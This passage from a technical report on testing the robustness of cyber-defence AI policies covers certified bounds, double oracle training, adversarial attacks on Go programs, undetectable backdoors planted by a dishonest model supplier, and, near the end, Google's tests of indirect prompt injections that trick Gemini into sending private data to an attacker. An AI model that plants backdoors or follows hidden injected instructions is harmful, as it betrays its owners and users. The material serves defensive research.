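(1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0,

where R is the total reward. For small β this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. Their proof is itself a relaxation. It replaces the attacker's permitted changes with a larger set of probability distributions that is easier to optimise over. If the attacker's change has size σ, for example, it can alter the probability of any event by at most 2Φ(0.5) − 1, or about 0.38.

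Li and colleagues tested policies on pole balancing, a lunar lander and a machine-replacement problem. Training policies to avoid risk generally improved the certified score, especially for larger attack budgets, until the policies became too cautious. The proof assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Li and colleagues cite Kumar and others, who showed for a similar certificate that the worst attacker can be reduced to one that uses its whole budget at the start.

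#### Small changes to inputs and free choice of actions

Neither certificate puts an upper limit on what an intruder can gain by choosing different actions. Both hold only if the true state responds to the defender's actions according to fixed rules. In a network simulator, those rules would have to include a particular attacker, such as the B-line script. The certificate would then cover B-line with slightly altered alerts, but not an intruder who takes another route through the network.

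Guarantees that assume small numerical changes also suit alerts poorly, because an alert is either present or absent. Suppose the policy receives 1 for an alert and 0 for none, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Hiding one alert uses a budget of 2σ, which reduces the 90% in the example to 24%. Hiding four uses 4σ and reduces it to 0.3%. A real intruder might hide dozens of alerts just by using a tool that the monitoring system doesn't recognise.

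*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a certified bound on the expected reward when an attacker has made a limited number of changes to the training data. This helps an owner who worries about corrupted logs, but it does not cover attacks on the finished policy either.

### Attacks that exist but take too long to find

The methods so far cover every attack, whether or not anyone could find it, so they ignore the attacker's compute limit. Cryptography offers a way to use that limit, as a seeded inspection schedule already does for the defender's random choices. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether the same idea could protect a classifier.

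The construction starts with an ordinary classifier that is wrong on at most a small share α of its inputs. For a much larger share β, some small change to the input makes it wrong. The construction then adds a digital signature to every input. The signature is made with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Each input gets a fresh pair of keys and carries the signature and public key with it. An error-correcting code protects the public key, so replacing it would take more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

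The new classifier first checks the signature. If the check fails, it reports tampering instead of giving an answer. Otherwise it passes the original part of the input to the old classifier.

If an attacker changes only the signature, the old classifier receives the same input and gives the same answer. Changing the input requires a new valid signature, which no polynomial-time attacker can forge if the scheme is secure. Replacing the key with the attacker's own requires too many changes. The error rate under attack therefore stays at about α.

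An attacker with unlimited compute can find a harmful change and try every possible signature until one passes. Because the signature is short, the total change is still small, and the error rate rises to about β. Signatures this short require one-way functions that take exponential time to reverse.

Some classifiers cannot report tampering instead of answering. A car, for example, has to act on a road sign even if the image looks suspicious. Garg and colleagues construct a second problem for classifiers that must always answer. In this problem, polynomial-time attackers cause almost no errors, while attackers with unlimited compute cause errors about half the time, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

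They also prove a converse. Suppose one can generate the classifier's inputs efficiently, and unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than polynomial-time ones. Then one can efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution that no efficient program can find. This would imply P ≠ NP, which no one has proved. So any proof that a classifier is safe from polynomial-time attackers but not from unlimited ones must rely on an unproved assumption.

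#### Why an ordinary network gets no such protection

In this construction, the protection comes entirely from the signature check. Without it, attackers can search for harmful changes, which they usually find quickly for image classifiers. Garg and colleagues leave open whether practical problems such as image classification can benefit from computational hardness.

The NP-hardness of verification doesn't limit the attacker's gain either, because it means only that some networks are hard to check. The weak points of a particular trained network may still be easy to find. An ordinary trained network also has no proof, like Rogaway's for protocols, that any successful attack on the policy could be turned into a solution to a problem believed to be hard.

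Computational hardness can also hinder the defender. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) shows that if some ordinary learning problems are computationally hard, learning certain robust classifiers is also computationally hard.

Signatures could still protect part of a network defence. If every machine signs and numbers its log messages, an intruder elsewhere cannot forge them or remove them unnoticed. But an intruder who controls a machine can probably use its signing key, and can also trigger genuine alerts that mislead the policy.

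#### A policy supplied by someone else

The same mathematics can hide a weakness from the owner. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest supplier can train a classifier with a secret key. The supplier can use the key to slightly change any input and switch the classifier's answer, while the classifier seems normal to everyone else.

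One version of the backdoor hides a signature check inside any classifier. A tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot feasibly find an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, but someone who reads the code might notice the check. Another version, for a particular type of simple network, is hidden even from a tester who has all the parameters and the training data, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

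A policy that picks an action from its observations is also a classifier, so the signature version should carry over if the attacker can influence enough of those observations. Influencing the timing and order of alerts might be enough. A trained attacker would then find nothing, and its gain would level off at a reassuringly low level, even though the supplier could gain much more.

A correct proof would still rule out a backdoor, since a backdoored policy does not satisfy the claim. But for networks in which nobody can detect the backdoor, no efficient verifier can reliably prove the clean versions safe. If one could, the owner could detect backdoors by checking which networks it failed to prove safe. The owner can avoid this problem by training the policy in-house, or limit the damage with safeguards that do not depend on the policy.

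### Limits that hold whatever the policy does

Suppose the owner of the two servers moves half of A's contents offline, so that a successful raid on A yields 1.5 instead of 3. No attacker can then gain more than 1.5 a night against any policy, even one that never inspects A. Against the policy with p = 0.6, raids on A and B now both yield 0.6 on average, so the policy's worst case falls from 1.2 to 0.6. This policy is optimal for the new game without any retraining.

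A rate limit can also cap the attacker's total gain if the attack has a time limit. If a gateway lets at most 2 gigabytes leave the network each hour, and an independent audit removes every intruder within 24 hours, an intruder can take at most 48 gigabytes before being removed. In general, if controls outside the policy limit the attacker's gain to c per step and end the attack after at most T steps, the total gain cannot exceed cT. The proof takes one multiplication, whatever the size of the network.

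An upper limit on the attacker's gain assumes that neither the learned policy nor the attacker can change the limit, so a gateway that the policy can reconfigure cannot guarantee it. The limit must also apply to the kind of harm that matters. For example, a cap on outgoing data does not stop an intruder from encrypting every disk.

Limiting the number of attempts is less conclusive, because a success rate estimated from failed tests applies only to the attacker in those tests. A better attacker might succeed on the first try, in which case the limit would not reduce the damage.

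The owner can also restrict the defender. An attacker who triggers false alarms may get the policy to wipe or isolate machines that the company needs. Capping the number of such actions limits this harm. In CAGE 2, allowing five uses of *Restore* per run limits their direct penalty to 5 points. A runtime shield is more selective because it blocks or replaces only actions that break a stated safety rule. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly in small problems with discrete states and actions.

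These restrictions can increase other losses. Once the policy has used its five restores, an intruder with administrator access on a sixth machine can stay there until the run ends. The cap on restores still limits the losses from false alarms, but any upper limit the tester calculated for the unrestricted policy no longer applies. The tester has to repeat the calculation for the restricted policy.

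## Does training against successive attackers make a cyber-defence policy harder to exploit?

A tester who finds a damaging attack can use it to train a better defender, then look for the next attack and repeat. In the two-server game, this simple loop never settles on one policy. A defender trained against raids on B learns to inspect B every night, which stops those raids but leaves A unprotected, so the attacker switches to A. The defender then learns to inspect A every night, and the attacker goes back to B.

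The double oracle procedure, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003, avoids this cycle by keeping the earlier policies. An oracle here is any method of finding a response to an opponent.

### The double oracle procedure

Each side starts with a small pool of policies. The procedure then repeats four steps.

1. Work out the payoff of every defender policy in the pool against every attacker policy in the pool.
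2. Solve this small game. The solution is a mixture for each side, meaning a probability for each policy in its pool.
3. Find each side's best response to the other side's mixture, searching all possible strategies and not just the pool.
4. Add the new responses to the pools and start again. Stop when neither response does better than the mixture it would replace.

Suppose the two-server game gains a third server, C, which is worth only 0.5 to the attacker. The defender's pool starts with "inspect A", and the attacker's pool starts with "raid B".

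| Round | Attacker's pool | Defender's mixture | Attacker's gain in the small game | Gain of a true best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raid B | Always inspect A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Raid B | Always inspect B | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | Raid A, raid B | Inspect A with probability 3/4, B with 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

After the first round, the defender adds "inspect B", which stops the only known attack. The attacker's best response is then to raid A. With both raids in the pool, the defender finds the optimal mixture. Raiding C would gain only 0.5 against that mixture, so the procedure stops without adding C to either pool. It would stop at the same point with a hundred servers like C.

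The second round of training raised the defender's exploitability from 0.25 to 2.25, though it later fell to zero. An extra round therefore doesn't always help, and an operator who has to stop early should compare the mixtures from several rounds instead of assuming that the last is the best.

With exact best responses, the procedure always reaches a Nash equilibrium in a finite game, because every round before the last adds at least one new strategy and the number of strategies is finite. But Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Policy Space Response Oracles* that the pools may have to grow until they contain every strategy. They also cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and Sandholm that the number of rounds can be exponential in partially observed games, such as network defence.

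### When training replaces exact responses

In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that adapts the procedure to games too large for exact calculation. PSRO uses simulation to get the payoffs in the first step and usually uses reinforcement learning to find the responses in the third. Programs inspired by PSRO have played the board game Barrage Stratego and the video game StarCraft at a high level.

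PSRO also does not require the second step to produce an equilibrium. A response trained against the equilibrium of a small pool can become too specialised, because that equilibrium may give most policies in the pool no weight. In the second round above, for example, the defender's mixture gave "inspect A" no weight. One remedy is to give every policy in the pool a minimum probability, so that the new response trains against all of them.

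The convergence guarantee is weaker with learned responses. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO still reaches an equilibrium of a finite game if it runs for enough rounds and the search always has some chance of finding an improvement where one exists. In practice, testers stop after a fixed number of rounds or when training no longer finds improvements, and they cannot tell whether no improvement exists or the search missed one.

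Suppose server A is so hard to reach that the attacker never learns to raid it during training. In the second round, the attacker finds only the raid on C. The defender adds "inspect C" and settles on inspecting B on two-thirds of nights and C on the rest. The attacker gains 0.33 a night in the small game, and neither side finds anything better in training, so the procedure stops. But the defender never inspects A, and an attacker who raids it gains 3 every night.

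Frans Oliehoek and colleagues call a result like this a resource-bounded equilibrium, which the survey defines as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (Nash equilibrium).

If a tester could prove that each final response was within ε of the best, the defender's exploitability would be at most 2ε. This is because, if the small game's value is w, no attacker could gain more than w + ε against the defender's mixture, and the attacker's mixture would guarantee the attacker at least w − ε. Reinforcement learning does not supply such an ε, so it does not give this guarantee.

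### Deploying a mixture

The finished defender is a set of policies, each with a probability. The operator uses these probabilities to draw one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. In the two-server game, an episode is one night.

Drawing only once for the whole deployment would be a mistake, because the defender would inspect the same server every night. An attacker that identifies this server gains an average of 1.5 a night, as much as if it could see each inspection in advance.

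An intruder on a real network may also be able to guess from the defender's early moves which policy it faces. PSRO can account for this if the attackers have memory and a new defender policy is drawn for each training episode. But a real intrusion may last for months and has no obvious starting point, so the operator needs a rule for when to redraw the policy. If that rule differs from the one used in training, the measured payoffs may no longer apply.

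### Results for cyber-defence agents

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, apply double oracle to defenders trained by deep reinforcement learning. Each round takes a lot of compute because it trains new policies for both sides. To speed up training, they use potential-based reward shaping, which adds the same kind of bonus as CyGym and doesn't change which response is best. A bonus that did change the best response could steer the search towards the wrong responses and undermine the convergence guarantee.

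They also extend the procedure to multiple response oracles, so that each side can use several training methods. Kiely and colleagues found that even similar algorithms learned different defences in CAGE 2, so one method may well find a response that another misses. Using several methods therefore makes the procedure less likely to end early because one algorithm missed a response. The extension also lets researchers compare published methods by entering their policies in the same game.

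Miles's 2024 poster *AI vs. AI* reports estimated exploitability in two simulators, before and after training with a framework of this kind built by BAE Systems. The poster comes from a defence research programme at Frazer-Nash Consultancy, a British engineering firm.

| Simulator | How the attacker was trained | Initial exploitability | Final exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | PPO, a reinforcement learning method | 39.52 | −12.50 |
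| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

The poster describes these changes as reductions of 132% and 81%, which agree with the figures: the first is (39.52 + 12.50)/39.52, or 1.32.

A negative exploitability is impossible under the usual definition, but the poster defines the term differently. It measures how much the attacker gains by switching from its current tactics to a newly trained response:

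u(π, new attacker) − u(π, current attacker).

The initial figure is good evidence of a weakness, because a new attacker gained 39.52 more than the existing ones. The final figure, −12.50, means that the new attacker gained 12.50 less than the existing ones. A true best response would never do worse than they did, since the attacker could keep its current tactics. The final figure therefore shows at most that this search found no improvement.

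Miles describes the result as "red unable to win", which claims more than the definition supports, because the existing attackers may still be doing considerable damage.

The defender can be suboptimal even when this measure is a true zero. In the first round of the three-server example, the attacker raids B while the defender always inspects A. The attacker can't gain by switching, so the poster's measure would be zero, but the policy's exploitability is 0.25 because a better defender exists. Double oracle has found an equilibrium only when neither side can improve.

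The CAGE 2 result is still encouraging. A training method that found a large improvement at the start did not find one at the end, which suggests that the defender had lost the weaknesses this method could exploit. The result is weaker evidence if the final search was less thorough than the first, and the poster gives no training budgets or error margins. In the PrimAITE result, which is easier to interpret, the attacker could still gain by switching, but only about a fifth as much as before.

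### CyGym and larger networks

Lanier and Vorobeychik built CyGym to be solved by a procedure like PSRO, and report that the resulting strategies tend to outperform simple rules for both attacker and defender. But the game is not zero-sum. The defender earns points for ordinary work the network completes, and loses points for the actions it takes and for compromised machines. The attacker gains from compromised machines, but the lost work doesn't affect its score.

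An equilibrium of such a game does not bound the defender's worst loss. If an attacker gains 2 from copying a file and 2 from shutting down a factory, it may choose to copy the file, and the small game may give the shutdown no weight, even though a shutdown would harm the defender far more. An owner who wants a worst-case estimate should run the procedure with an attacker rewarded for the defender's losses.

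CyGym also models zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the defender doesn't yet know about. Both players know the probability distribution the exploits are drawn from, but only the attacker knows which ones it holds. An exploit joins the list of known attacks once the attacker has used it and the defender has discovered and analysed it. A defender can therefore train for exploits it has never seen, but only if they resemble those in the distribution.

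Lanier and Vorobeychik report that MetaDOAR, their later system for large networks, achieved an average payoff of 0.14 per machine on a network of 1,000 machines, compared with 0.07 for the next-best methods. With 10,000 machines, the payoffs were 0.010 and 0.007.

These payoffs average the attacker's and the defender's results, so they do not measure exploitability. The paper describes the game as zero-sum, but in a zero-sum game this average would always be zero, so the experiments must have used payoffs that let both sides do well at once. On the 1,000-machine network, the average payoff levelled off after about three rounds. The procedure may have come close to an equilibrium, or training may have stopped finding better responses.

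### Which payoffs have to be accurate

PSRO has to estimate many payoffs, each of which takes repeated simulator runs. Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling, from Lanier and colleagues, measures only some of these payoffs and predicts the others.

The method trains a group of small neural networks to predict payoffs, using every payoff measured so far. It scores an unmeasured pairing higher if the estimated equilibrium uses both policies often and if the networks' predictions of its payoff differ more. It then simulates the pairing with the highest score. Occasionally it picks a pairing at random instead, because two policies that the networks treat as similar may have very different payoffs.

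To trust the result, a tester needs to know how much errors in the estimated payoffs can distort it. If τ is the largest error in any estimated payoff, the standard bound is that a player at an equilibrium of the estimated game can gain at most 2τ by switching policies. The bound is 2τ because the estimates may understate the payoff from switching by τ and overstate the payoff from staying by τ.

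This bound counts every error equally, even in pairings that have no effect on the solution. Lanier and colleagues instead weight each error by how often the opponent uses the policy concerned. Let eᵢⱼ be the error in the defender's payoff when its policy i meets attacker policy j, and let qⱼ be the probability of j in the attacker's mixture. Then the defender can gain at most

2 maxᵢ Σⱼ qⱼ |eᵢⱼ|

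by switching to another policy in its pool. A matching formula for the attacker uses the defender's probabilities.

Suppose there are a hundred minor servers like C as well as A and B, and both pools contain a policy for every server. That makes 102 × 102 = 10,404 pairings. Every estimate is accurate to within 0.02, except in the 10,000 pairings where the defender inspects a minor server and the attacker raids a minor server, which may be wrong by 0.5. The standard bound is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is more than the game value. The weighted bound is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, because neither equilibrium mixture uses the minor servers, so only the other 404 pairings can affect it.

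Lanier and colleagues report that their bounds are four to six times tighter than the standard one on three synthetic games. That figure is for a sharper version than the formula above, one that also accounts for whether each error is too high or too low. The sharper version averaged 25% of the standard bound, while the formula above averaged 47%.

All these versions require the true payoffs, which the researchers knew in their synthetic games but a tester would not know in practice. Only a separate certificate avoids this requirement, although the paper's conclusion says that its bounds do not need the true payoffs. To calculate the certificate, the tester must have measured every pairing between policies that the two mixtures use. When checking whether a player could gain by switching, the tester assumes the highest possible payoff for every unmeasured pairing and adds a margin for sampling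 error.

The sampling method also produced better solutions for the same amount of simulation. In one set of tests, each method could measure 5% of the payoffs in each of twelve rounds. On the first synthetic game, the sampling method reduced exploitability to 2.4% of the payoff range, compared with 11.3% when the pairings were chosen at random. On Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing soldiers between battlefields, the figures were 8.2% and 29.3%. Measuring every payoff took about three times as much simulation and gave no significant improvement on the first game, but it reduced exploitability to 4.5% on Blotto.

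The researchers also tested the method on CyGym and on a new game in which the machines are language-model agents and the attacker hides instructions in content that the agents read. In both settings, the method had the lowest exploitability at the smallest budgets, but each side's pool contained only six or seven policies.

#### Attackers outside the pool

The certificate covers only the policies in the pool. In the earlier example where training never discovers the raid on A, a tester could measure every payoff perfectly and certify zero exploitability. The certificate would be correct for the raids on B and C, but an attacker who raids A would still gain 3 a night.

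More accurate payoffs cannot fix this, because the problem is in the search for responses. A tester can train fresh attackers against the finished mixture, as researchers have done with Go programs, but only a proof can set an upper limit on how exploitable the mixture is. The relaxations described earlier also work for a mixture if the tester treats the policy drawn at the start of the episode as part of the defender's memory.

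### The price of pessimism

A defender prepared for the strongest attacker may do worse against ordinary ones. In the two-server game, the optimal policy loses 0.75 a night against a script that always raids A, while a defender who always inspects A loses nothing.

Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis studied this problem in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024), using a modified version of the YAWNING-TITAN simulator. A ransomware attacker tries to take over more than 80% of a 50-machine network, while the defender tries to remove the attacker or hold out until the run ends. The simulator also produces false alarms.

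They trained two defenders, each against an attacker that was learning at the same time. The "optimistic" defender faced an attacker that could see only the machines it controlled and their neighbours. The "pessimistic" defender faced one that could see everything the defender could. After 3,000 training episodes, the researchers tested both defenders over 500 episodes against each kind of attacker, and against a scripted attacker that neither had trained against.

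The optimistic defender did better on average, although each defender did relatively better in the setting it had trained for. The pessimistic defender used *Restore*, the action with the largest penalty, for 42% of its moves, compared with 33% for the optimistic one. It spent fewer moves making machines harder to attack. In its own setting, its scores clustered just below zero, which suggests it had learned to limit its losses instead of trying to win. Training it for up to 10,000 episodes made its results worse.

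Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating an attacker's knowledge significantly hurts the defender. But their experiment does not show how well an optimal worst-case policy would perform, because the pessimistic defender had become stuck on a poor policy. Its opponent also seems to have been weaker than intended. The attacker with limited knowledge did extremely well against the pessimistic defender, while the attacker with full knowledge did worse. If the fully informed attacker could see everything the other could, its worse result is one of the warning signs of a failed search described earlier.

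The training method may be partly to blame. When two policies learn at the same time, each trains against an opponent that keeps changing, and Galinkin and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause them to settle on poor strategies. Double oracle keeps the opponent's mixture fixed while it trains each response, and its pools retain earlier attackers that a defender might otherwise forget how to handle. The experiment did not test whether double oracle would have helped the pessimistic defender.

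Both defenders did well against the unfamiliar script. This is some evidence that training against attackers that learn can prepare a defender for simpler ones, even if the attacker model isn't quite right.

The owner can also partly control how much is lost to pessimism. Galinkin and colleagues recommend modelling what real attackers are likely to know, and PSRO can do this by restricting what the attacker can see and do while its response is being trained. These restrictions should match the attacker budget in the assurance claim. For example, if insiders are a realistic threat, an attacker who sees only neighbouring machines is too weak a model.

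An owner can also set a limit on the worst-case loss and optimise for ordinary attackers within it. Suppose the owner of the two servers can tolerate an expected loss of 0.9 a night. The defender can then inspect A with probability 0.9, which makes the expected loss 0.9 if the attacker raids B and 0.3 if the attacker raids A. The worst-case loss is 0.15 higher than under the optimal policy, but the loss to the crude script falls from 0.75 to 0.3. On a real network, the owner would need an upper bound on the attacker's gain to know that the worst case was still acceptable.

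## What happened when new attackers were trained against finished defences?

A defender that has trained against a series of attackers may still lose to the next one. The fullest measurements of this come from the board game Go, where researchers have trained new attackers against several finished defences and reported the compute both sides used.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when these studies began, trains and searches much as AlphaZero does. Its search effort is measured in visits, the number of continuations it simulates before each move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues estimate that a version from December 2023 plays at a superhuman level with only 64 visits per move (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

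### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers against a copy of KataGo whose parameters were fixed. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it could not read the parameters. Anyone who can run the software has the same access. The attacker's network started from random parameters and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. As in the Go experiments by Timbers and colleagues, the attacker faced a stronger target as it improved.

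The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. When they trained another attacker against the patched program, it found a completely different weakness.

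The new attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

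Human amateurs can beat this attacker, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A tester who judged attackers by their general playing strength would have rejected it.

Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later revised the estimate of KataGo's training compute upward, which reduced the figure to 10%. Both papers put the attacker's training at about 2,200 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of computation on a V100, an older graphics processor.

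Other people could use the attack with much less compute. A Go expert on the research team learned it from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without computer help. The trained attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never trained against.

### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness: training KataGo on known attack positions, alternating rounds of attack and defence, and changing the type of neural network. They trained new attackers against each finished program. In the final tests, the attackers always used 600 visits per move.

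| Defender | Defender's visits per move | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Original ring attack | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, known positions | 4,096 | Retuned ring attack | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, known positions | 65,536 | Retuned ring attack | 27% | 13% |
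| KataGo, December 2023, known positions | 512 | "Gift" attack | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more known positions | 4,096 | Retuned ring attack | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more known positions | 65,536 | Retuned ring attack | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 512 | New attacker | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 4,096 | Ninth attacker in the series | 59% | 26% |
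| Nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | Ninth attacker in the series | 42% | 26% |
| Different network type | 65,536 | Retuned ring attack | 78% | 467% |

#### Training on known positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions typical of the ring attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker then stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days against defended versions, and it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version that used 4,096 visits.

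Later versions had more of this training and still lost to retuned attackers. In Tseng and colleagues' headline result, retuning raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92% with 8% of the compute used for the defence. They don't state the search setting for that figure, so the rates in the table are easier to interpret.

They also found a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack does not involve a ring, so examples of rings would not have prepared KataGo for it. The attack works much less well when KataGo searches more.

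In February 2024 the developer added positions from both new attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. The researchers then trained one more ring attacker, which won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

That attacker took 293 GPU-days of new training, or about ten V100s running for a month. This was about 0.7% of the defender's training compute. The 9% in the table also counts the training of the older attacker that the new one started from. The 0.7% figure is the relevant one for an intruder who can download an existing attacker and adapt it.

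The ring attacks all look alike to a human player, and anyone who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop the others. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea.

#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training a defender and training an attacker. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The next attacker trained against the improved defender. This is simpler than PSRO because each side trained against one opponent instead of a mixture. However, the defender's training data still included games from earlier rounds.

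The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. To test it properly, the researchers trained a ninth attacker in the same series and two others outside it, which were never trained against the intermediate defenders. One of those two won 81% of its games against the final defender at 512 visits, after using just under 5% of the defender's compute. It had slightly more visits per move than its opponent, but that explains little of its success. Even with no search, it won 13% of its games.

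At 4,096 visits, however, this attacker won only 4% of its games, and the other outside attacker's win rate fell from 91% at 512 visits to 5%. The ninth attacker in the series still won 59% at 4,096 visits, so a tester with only the two outside attackers might have wrongly concluded that the defender was safe as long as it searched enough.

As in the AlphaZero experiments, an attacker that wins fewer than half its games has not gained more than the game value. The ninth attacker's 42% win rate still exposes a weakness, because that attacker plays poor Go apart from the trap. An opponent that used the same trap and otherwise played well would presumably win more than half its games.

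An ordinary strong opponent can also give a better estimate of a policy's worst-case performance than a specialised attacker. With both programs using 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 version of KataGo beat the nine-round defender in 66% of games, while the ninth attacker won 59%. The defence had made KataGo slightly weaker at normal Go, though still superhuman.

Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took far more compute than training the defenders. The attackers used 5,114 GPU-days and the defenders 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. This is consistent with the claim that an attacker needs less than 5% of the defender's compute, because that percentage includes KataGo's original training, which took 21,681 GPU-days, in the defender's total. The defence itself added about 6,600 GPU-days, including the compute for the attackers it trained against, and the successful outside attacker used about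 21% of that amount.

#### Why some intermediate defenders looked robust

The fifth, sixth and eighth defenders did much better than the others against the attackers trained to beat them. Plotting how often each attacker beat its own defender could make it look as if the defence had worked in those rounds and then failed in the ninth.

Tseng and colleagues instead think those three attackers got stuck. Their training progressed slowly, and the sixth and eighth trained for only about 300 GPU-days each. The ninth attacker trained for about 1,000 GPU-days and could beat every defender in the series, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier defenders therefore had weaknesses that their own attackers had missed.

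The researchers cannot rule out that those weaknesses were harder to find, but they consider it equally plausible that the attackers settled on the first strategy that worked a little and kept refining it. Progress can also be sudden. The original ring attacker improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then found a strategy that worked even against deep search.

Testers can catch some of these failures by saving every attacker and defender and playing each attacker against each defender. This takes much less compute than training another attacker, and a later attacker may show that an earlier low estimate was wrong.

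#### A different type of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group of stones is safe that fails on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals.

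The original ring attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. A retuned version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolutional networks therefore cannot be the sole cause of the weakness. The researchers suspect that self-play training is responsible, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never learn to handle positions that both sides avoid.

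The 467% in the table is high partly because the program had trained for only 563 GPU-days, and the attacker's total of 2,632 included all the work on the original ring attack. It doesn't mean that this program was unusually hard to attack. The retuning alone took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the defender's compute. A percentage may be small simply because the defender took a lot of compute to train, or large because it took little.

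These results cover programs up to May 2024, when KataGo's developer began releasing stronger networks with a larger design. Tseng and colleagues did not attack those networks, so the win rates may not apply to later versions.

### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues use three definitions, because a program can resist attack in one sense and fail in another.

A program has *human robustness* if it doesn't make serious mistakes that a person would avoid. It fails this standard if an observer who knows everything could hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill, who would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. None of the defended Go programs met the standard, since an amateur could have avoided the losing moves almost every time.

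*Training-compute robustness* measures how much compute it takes to train a successful attacker. For a policy π and a level p, it is

R(π, p) = min C(τ) over those training methods τ in a set T whose attackers beat π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games.

C(τ) is the compute used for training, and the attacker may use no more compute per move than π does. This is nearly the inverse of bounded exploitability, since it fixes the attacker's success and finds the smallest training budget that achieves it.

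Under this definition, robustness depends heavily on the attacker's access. An attacker who can read π's parameters can copy the policy without training and win half the games against it, so the robustness at p = 0.5 is zero. Robustness also depends on the choice of T, because a hard-coded attack in T would bring the minimum close to zero at any level.

Each successful attack gives an upper bound on R. The new attacker that beat the nine-round defender shows that 1,401 GPU-days are enough to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but a better method might need far less compute. An owner would rather have a lower bound, meaning an amount of compute below which no attack can succeed, but experiments of this kind cannot supply one.

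*Inference-compute robustness* measures how quickly the attacker's win rate falls as the defender searches more. The baseline for comparison is how quickly the defender improves against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. Against the strongest attackers, the defended programs needed more extra search to recover than this baseline. They did better against the gift attack and the outside attackers. A network defender that chooses actions directly from alerts, without searching, has no comparable way to use more compute.

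### Google's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on Gemini, its widely used language model, which can read a user's emails and calendar and act on the user's behalf. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or other document that the model will read, hoping the model follows them instead of the user's request.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes tests on simulated conversations containing invented private data, such as passport numbers. An attack succeeded if Gemini took an action that would have sent the data to the attacker. Automated methods wrote hidden instructions, tried them on the model and revised them based on its responses. The researchers then tested each attack on conversations that had not been used to develop it. Against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0, a highly successful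 attack cost less than $10 to produce.

The first tests covered eight defences that left the model unchanged, including added warnings and separate checks for suspicious text. Each defence faced three attack methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as attacks developed without the defence. In the other eight they did worse, probably because the defence made it harder to tell which changes to the attack were helping, as some image-classifier defences do.

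Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful attacks paired with safe responses. In a fixed set of 1,799 test prompts, attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

They then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives success rates for attempts to obtain a passport number.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
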